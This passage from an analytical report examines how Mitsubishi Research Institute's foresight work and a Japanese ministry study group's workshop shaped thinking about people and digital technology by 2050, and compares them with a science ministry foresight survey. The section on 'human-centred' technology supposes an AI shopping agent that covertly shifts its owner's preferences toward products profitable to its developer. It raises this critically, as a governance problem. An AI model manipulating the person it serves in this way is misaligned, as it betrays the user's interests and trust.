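| Inequality | Everyone can use technology to fulfil themselves | Unequal access widens gaps |
| Privacy and security | People control their own privacy, physical and digital | No means of protection from third parties |
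| Conversation | People exchange ideas safely | Fear of risk prevents honest talk |
| Social consensus | Empathy makes agreement possible | People are indifferent to others |
| Communications industry | Varied firms use their strengths | Only firms that control key technology and data grow |
| Public services | Fair access to services designed for physical and digital life | Services assume physical space only |

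On trust, the secretariat asked how to secure confidence in AI and what to do about the manipulation of information. These questions cover the deceptive agents in Group A's story but not the response to them, in which people measure one another's trustworthiness and so create a class system. A society could therefore reach the desired side of this fork, with reliable AI, and still have such a class system.

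The workshop offers less support for the fork on dependence. Group A worried that children would over-adapt to new technology, but neither group described people losing the ability to think. The idea may come more from an earlier talk by Noda, who argued that children born since 2010 can avoid relying entirely on AI's answers if they have real curiosity. The secretariat asked what use of AI is right at each age and how AI should support people. Both questions matter, but the focus on age could draw attention away from adults, who can also lose skills they stop using.

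The workshop contributed most on privacy. The secretariat asked whether today's concept of privacy will still be adequate, how people can manage the vast amount of information about them, and how to build safe spaces in practice. Group A's shelter went directly into this fork. The shelter does not appear in the briefing paper's summaries of the talks, so it is the best evidence that the workshop produced an idea the speakers had not already supplied. It also prevents others from collecting data, whereas most privacy rules govern what they may do with data after collecting it.

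All ten forks pair a good future with a bad one, as MRI did in 2019, and the secretariat gave no probabilities for either. A planner can use the list to check what a policy has overlooked, but not to decide which problem should get money first. The organisers had confined the exercise to Japan, but the list includes geopolitics because Group B imagined a country that supplies a new technology and forbids other countries to use it. The fork on the communications industry has no obvious source in either group's results, though a communications ministry would understandably be concerned about it.

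### Comparison with the science ministry's survey

The science ministry's research institute published its 12th foresight survey on 6 March 2026, four days before the study group first met. The survey is partly an alternative to the workshop, though the secretariat's reference handout for the June meeting reproduced some of its slides. Its researchers spent three years on horizon scanning, visioning, a Delphi survey and scenarios, and used each method to make up for gaps in the others.

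The institute began its visioning with what people wanted. Okamura's *Co-creating Desired Futures from Diverse Individual Values* (個々人の多様な価値観に基づく「ありたい」未来像の共創, 2024) explains that it gathered the views of about 260 people, nearly 40 per cent of them in their twenties. It kept its scanning material out of these workshops so that familiar visions would not sway participants too much. The study group did the opposite, with ten talks before anyone coined a word. Okamura found the workshops' visions more down to earth, and less edgy and eccentric, than those based on what technology could do. She also listed the number of participants and how well they represented the public as open problems. These problems are much worse for the study group, which had eight participants, none of them a clerk, a driver or a care worker.

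Okamura, Ogura and Kuroki (2025) report in *The Scenario Study of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (第12回科学技術予測調査シナリオ調査) that 46 researchers, practitioners and officials developed the scenarios in four groups over 14 workshops. Forty members of the public commented on the drafts. Each group wrote three scenarios, one each for collapse, growth and transformation. The growth scenarios give planners a middle case that the secretariat's pairs lack. In one collapse scenario, people lose their creativity by depending on AI, while in the matching transformation scenario AI becomes a partner in dialogue. This contrast is close to the secretariat's fork on dependence, and the institute's team had described it months before the workshop.

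According to Kyakkan Nippon, more than 4,700 experts gave their views in the Delphi survey. They expected society to have a system for recording and sharing personal experiences, including a person's state of mind, by 2037. Group A's courtroom needs almost exactly this, so the experts' forecast places its basic technology well within the 2050 horizon. They put a social security system similar to universal basic income at 2041, and a halving of average working hours through AI and robots at 2038. These dates are collective judgements, not probabilities, but planners can use them and later check them against what happened.

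However, expert surveys can also miss developments, since even 4,700 experts can only put dates on those that someone has thought to ask about. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts* (デルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移), searched every survey for topics that mention AI. They found 13 in 1987, none in 2010, shortly before the present AI boom took off, and 44 in 2025. The count follows the booms in AI research with a lag, because the organisers choose topics a few years before publication. The lack of topics mentioning AI in 2010 supports Fujimoto's case for imagining breaks with the present.

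The workshop could supply some of those questions. The 2025 Delphi survey included a personal AI for each individual, similar to Fujimoto's praise agent, and experts gave it an importance score of 63, compared with 85 for stopping the spread of disinformation. A panel could also estimate when a signal-blocking shelter might become practical, or how likely courts are to accept recorded memories. A three-hour workshop is also short enough to repeat with carers, clerks and teenagers, which would show whether other groups also imagine implanted chips and the wish to escape them.

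## How the work reaches ministries and companies

Public documents show that Japanese ministries have listened to MRI, paid it for research and adopted one of its methods. It is much harder to establish whether a ministry or a company has ever changed a decision because of the visions.

### Advice on a shrinking country

Takeda presented the 2019 vision to the land ministry's expert committee on the long-term outlook for national land at its fourth meeting, on 27 January 2020. Most of her slides described the vision, but in the last three she advised the committee on its own work.

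Takeda recommended that Japan plan for growth and shrinkage at the same time. To grow, it should exploit new technology, weaker barriers of distance and language, and rising incomes in Asia. Its plan for shrinkage should take population decline, ageing and natural disasters as given.

She was blunter about infrastructure than the vision itself, saying Japan had to decide what to keep, use and maintain. She also wanted the government to set priorities for repairing ageing structures and protecting against disasters together. Otherwise, one office could strengthen a bridge against earthquakes while another planned to close the road that crosses it.

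She added that companies with a duty to serve everyone face falling demand, whether they run telephone networks, power grids, postal services or hospitals. She therefore advised them to share data and manage services together across wide regions.

MRI's population estimate makes it look more urgent to decide which infrastructure to keep. The smaller cities outside the Tokyo and Osaka areas had 36.2 million people in 2015. The official projection shows a 24 per cent loss by 2045, while MRI's estimate implies a 35 per cent loss by 2050. A planner who trusted MRI's figure would keep fewer roads and pipes in those cities. But the estimate rests on survey answers, which are a poor basis for deciding what to close.

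The presentation shows that the committee heard MRI's advice, but not that it acted on it. Later land policy that resembled the advice would be weak evidence of influence. Takeda asked the ministry to speed up "compact plus network", an existing policy of concentrating homes and services in fewer places and linking them, and any competent adviser looking at Japan's population figures might have suggested the same. Policies that used ideas MRI invented, such as "one-skill" towns and "Lohas" areas, would be stronger evidence, especially if the committee had credited MRI for them.

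The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, has a later set of MRI slides on its website. The slides combine the 2019 vision with the trends MRI revised in 2025, but they give no date or speaker's name, so they are weaker evidence even of who heard the presentation. MRI lists "human-centred use of technology" among the features of the Japan it wants in 2050 but doesn't define the phrase, which the communications ministry's study group later found difficult.

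### Research the communications ministry paid for

In March 2019, MRI finished *The Future of the Digital Economy* (デジタル経済の将来像に関する調査研究), a contract study for the communications ministry. Its purpose was to identify the problems a digital economy would bring, suggest responses and describe the society that might follow.

Much of the argument concerns the cost of producing an extra copy of something and the cost of making a deal. Training another human driver takes time and money, but a company that has developed an AI driver can copy it for almost nothing. Making a deal includes finding a seller, comparing offers, negotiating and checking delivery. MRI drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist partly because doing some work inside an organisation avoids the costs of making deals. If digital technology lowers these costs, firms can be smaller and more people can work for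 themselves.

MRI applied the same reasoning to government. A person could live in Japan, work for a company in Singapore and buy goods from Germany. The people who use a country's public services would then no longer be the same as the people who pay its taxes.

Seven months later, the 2019 vision listed a digital economic sphere and a changing role for government among its trends. The ministry had already paid MRI to study the subject, so it may also have influenced MRI.

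The ministry probably used the study for its 2019 white paper on information and communications. One chapter of the white paper covers what Society 5.0, the government's name for a society built around digital technology, needs to "show its true value" (真価を発揮する). MRI used the same Japanese phrase in the title of its chapter on what the digital economy needs. The shared phrase suggests a link, but the ministry could have given it to MRI in its instructions. Even if the ministry did use the study, that would show only that MRI helped it explain the digital economy, because a white paper does not commit the government to spending money or changing a law.

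The second study, *Digital Technology for Economic Recovery after COVID-19* (ポストコロナの経済再生に向けたデジタル活用に関する調査研究, 2021), has a clearer purpose. MRI wrote it as basic material for deciding how to promote digitalisation. The ministry set the topics in its specification, from the history of Japan's IT strategies to the technologies that might spread after the pandemic.

MRI reported that Japan ranked 27th of 63 economies for digital competitiveness in 2020, and last for corporate agility and the use of big data. It also found that the government had concentrated on online applications for public services and neglected the offices that process them. When residents applied online for a pandemic payment in 2020, the offices had not digitised their own work, and the online forms added to the confusion. MRI recommended digitising the whole process.

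The study came too late to influence the largest decision in its field. On 9 February 2021, the cabinet approved the bills to create the Digital Agency and reform digital policy, and MRI did not interview its outside experts until 8 to 25 March. The ministry could still have used the findings to carry out the reforms or plan later ones, but the study's stated purpose is not evidence that it did.

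MRI also found that Japan stopped using outside evaluators to check progress on its IT strategies after the change of government in 2009. Without regular evaluation, it is hard to tell which measures worked, let alone which consultant's advice led to them.

### A seat on the study group

MRI had a more direct role in the study group on people and digital technology. Under its terms of reference, the group looks for ways people and digital technology can coexist in a society with high well-being by around 2050. Its subjects include the proper relationship between people and technology, the abilities people will need, and what developers should take into account. The group reports to the director of the ministry's research institute and can make recommendations but not set policy.

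Only two members, Fujimoto and Hakuhodo's Noda, come from private companies. At the first meeting Yano, a professor of medicine, asked whether the group would make recommendations for industry and education. According to the minutes, the organisers replied that the direction would depend on members' proposals. Members therefore have a real chance to influence the result.

Under the secretariat's two-year plan of 10 March, members would discuss the whole subject in the first year and selected topics in the second. The secretariat expected them to separate the tasks that society can leave to technology from those that people should do themselves. It also wanted principles for making digital technology a "trustworthy companion", which is close to MRI's idea of AI as a working partner. In his proposal for the same meeting, Fujimoto asked members to start from people, and the secretariat's plan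 contained a similar phrase. The two papers appeared on the same day, so the similarity does not show who influenced whom.

His effect on the group's procedure is much clearer. The group held the workshop he proposed, and the secretariat drew its ten forks from the discussion. This is the best-documented case of MRI's foresight work changing what a ministry did. It changed how one group discussed the future, but no policy has yet followed.

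### What "human-centred" means when AI shapes intentions

The secretariat reviewed the group's work at the seventh meeting, on 27 October 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the secretariat's two-page paper divided the subject into four layers: social systems, people, digital services and spaces, and the underlying technology. In the layer on people, the secretariat asked what "human-centred" would mean in a future society.

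The secretariat observed that AI is beginning to make judgements and act, as well as produce information. AI agents and neurotechnology, which reads or influences brain activity, can affect how a person thinks and forms intentions. Robots and touch technology extend what the body can do. When people, AI and robots work together in a network, it becomes harder to say who made a decision or who is responsible for it. The secretariat concluded that the modern idea of a person as an autonomous decision-maker may need rethinking.

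AI can change what people want, which is a problem for the usual understanding of human-centred technology as technology that serves what people want. A shopping agent, for example, could gradually lead its owner to prefer the products that earn its developer the most, and then satisfy every request without serving the owner well. MRI's recommendation that everyone have an AI working partner makes the problem more pressing, because a partner that people consult all day has many chances to influence them.

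The secretariat proposed that the group work out what "human-centred" should mean and study how to govern the information environment, given its effects on thinking. It planned to hear from experts on democracy, general-purpose AI, and online services including social media, search and advertising. The group would end the first year with a list of issues and examine them in depth in the next fiscal year.

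Two outside speakers at the October meeting showed how hard this governance would be. Tomokiyo Kokubo, a constitutional lawyer at Keio University, argued that consent is not enough to decide when technology may interfere with a person's thinking. Users cannot easily give proper consent, he said, because the technology is specialised and its effects are hard to foresee. He asked the group to consider banning some kinds of interference outright and to discuss a right to disconnect from AI.

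Satoshi Nishida, a brain researcher at a national communications institute, expected brain-machine interfaces to be in partial use by 2050. He thought reading information from the brain would be possible by then but writing to it would remain difficult. Ryota Kanai of the neurotechnology company Araya had been more optimistic at the April meeting. According to the minutes, he expected the market for cognition and memory to grow over the next ten years, and he expected people to become able to store memories, recall them at will and share them.

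If Nishida is right, policy on intentions should begin with products people already use. Profiling and targeted political advertising require no implant, and Kokubo pointed out that they are already steps towards influencing how people think.

### Which ideas came from the workshop

Several of the October themes also appeared in the workshop, but most of them had an earlier source. The table compares the themes with the workshop and other contributions to the group.

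| October theme | In the June workshop | Elsewhere in the group's work |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in forming intentions | Tampering with memories and awareness | The terms of reference in March; Oyama's question in April |
| Neurotechnology | Implanted chips and rights over mental activity | Kanai's talk in April |
| Extension of the body | Help for older people and people with disabilities | Masaaki Mochimaru's talk in April; two talks in May |
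| Inequality | Unequal access to technology; fixed social classes | The talk by the economist Inoue in April |
| Democracy and consensus | Indifference to war and social class | Expert hearings still to come |

The central question came up before the workshop. The ministry warned in the terms of reference that digital technology could influence people's decisions and sometimes restrict their freedom. In April, Oyama, one of the members, asked about people who direct AI without having learned to do the work themselves. He worried that they might believe they were in charge while the AI led them where it wanted to go. His worry is very close to the secretariat's concern about intentions, closer than anything in the workshop.

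The secretariat's idea that the boundaries of the human being are shifting probably also came from the April meeting. Kanai predicted there that the boundary between the body and AI would disappear, and Mochimaru, of a national research institute, described technology that extends people's abilities while preserving their sense that they are the ones acting. Talks at the May meeting also covered the body and AI that acts in the physical world.

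Consensus-building is more likely to have come through the workshop. It was one of the ten forks in the August summary, and the secretariat used the same term alongside "democracy" in October. But democracy would appear on almost any list of issues for a future society, so the match is only moderate evidence.

The workshop's most original idea, Group A's signal-blocking shelter, is not among the October themes that Nihon Jiji Shimbun listed. Kokubo's right to disconnect resembles Group A's right to resist chips, but he reached it through constitutional law. If the group takes up his proposal next year, Group A's shelter could help members work out what disconnecting would require, since a legal right would be of little use to someone who had nowhere to escape the signals.

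Fujimoto's method therefore influenced how the group worked more than it influenced the question the group reached. Even without the workshop, the ministry would probably have asked what "human-centred" means.

### What MRI offers companies

MRI reaches companies through a membership network, the Initiative for Co-creating the Future, and through a list of social problems it has issued since 2017. MRI also drew on the list for the 2019 vision. Takeda used it to identify six fields in which digital technology and physical products could solve problems: wellness, water and food, energy and the environment, transport, disaster prevention and infrastructure, and education. For each field she gave examples of what a company could develop, such as suits that help people move independently or systems that track food to reduce waste.

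MRI's November 2025 survey of public attitudes covered 30 of the problems. Respondents gave little weight to long-term goals, which matters to companies because a problem that is important in a vision of 2040 or 2050 can still attract few customers today. In July 2026 MRI extended an AI-based service that helps companies develop strategy.

These activities let MRI present its ideas to managers, but there is no independent public evidence that a company changed a plan because of either vision. Good evidence would be a company's own account of an investment it made or cancelled, including which part of MRI's work persuaded it. Membership of the network is much weaker evidence, because a company might join to meet partners or follow a market it had already chosen.

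### Selling what the visions recommend

In its visions, MRI urges spending in fields where it also sells services, so a ministry that accepts its case for digital public services may then hire MRI to help provide them. With that incentive, even an honest analyst may look harder for problems the firm can solve.

MRI replies that putting ideas into practice is openly part of its purpose, which is a good answer to anyone who suspects a hidden motive. Practical work can also improve its advice, since a firm that has built a system for a local government knows what goes wrong. But MRI still has the incentive, and its experience does not make it a neutral judge of whether a town needs such a system.

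Some of MRI's advice went against its apparent interest. In the 2021 study, MRI told the communications ministry that public bodies and companies depended too heavily on outside IT vendors, and that this had weakened their ability to buy systems well. MRI runs an IT services business itself, so it would have had little reason to write this if it only wanted to sell more systems. Its advice to plan for shrinkage is a less clear example, because deciding which roads and pipes to abandon also creates work for consultants.

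The study group has a similar problem. Fujimoto proposed a method that his employer, MRI, had developed, and a ministry's use of it is good publicity for the company. The terms of reference cover the publication of papers and minutes but have no rule on declaring members' commercial interests. This also affects Noda's employer, an advertising company, because the secretariat has put advertising on the list for future hearings.

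Publishing the papers at least lets outsiders trace who proposed what. It would also help if members declared their employers' interests before the group chooses its topics for the second year. When a ministry pays for a study, it could hire one firm to diagnose the problem and another to build the solution. Splitting the work this way would lose some of the practical knowledge MRI claims as an advantage, but the ministry could get it back by having the builders review the diagnosis before it commits any money.
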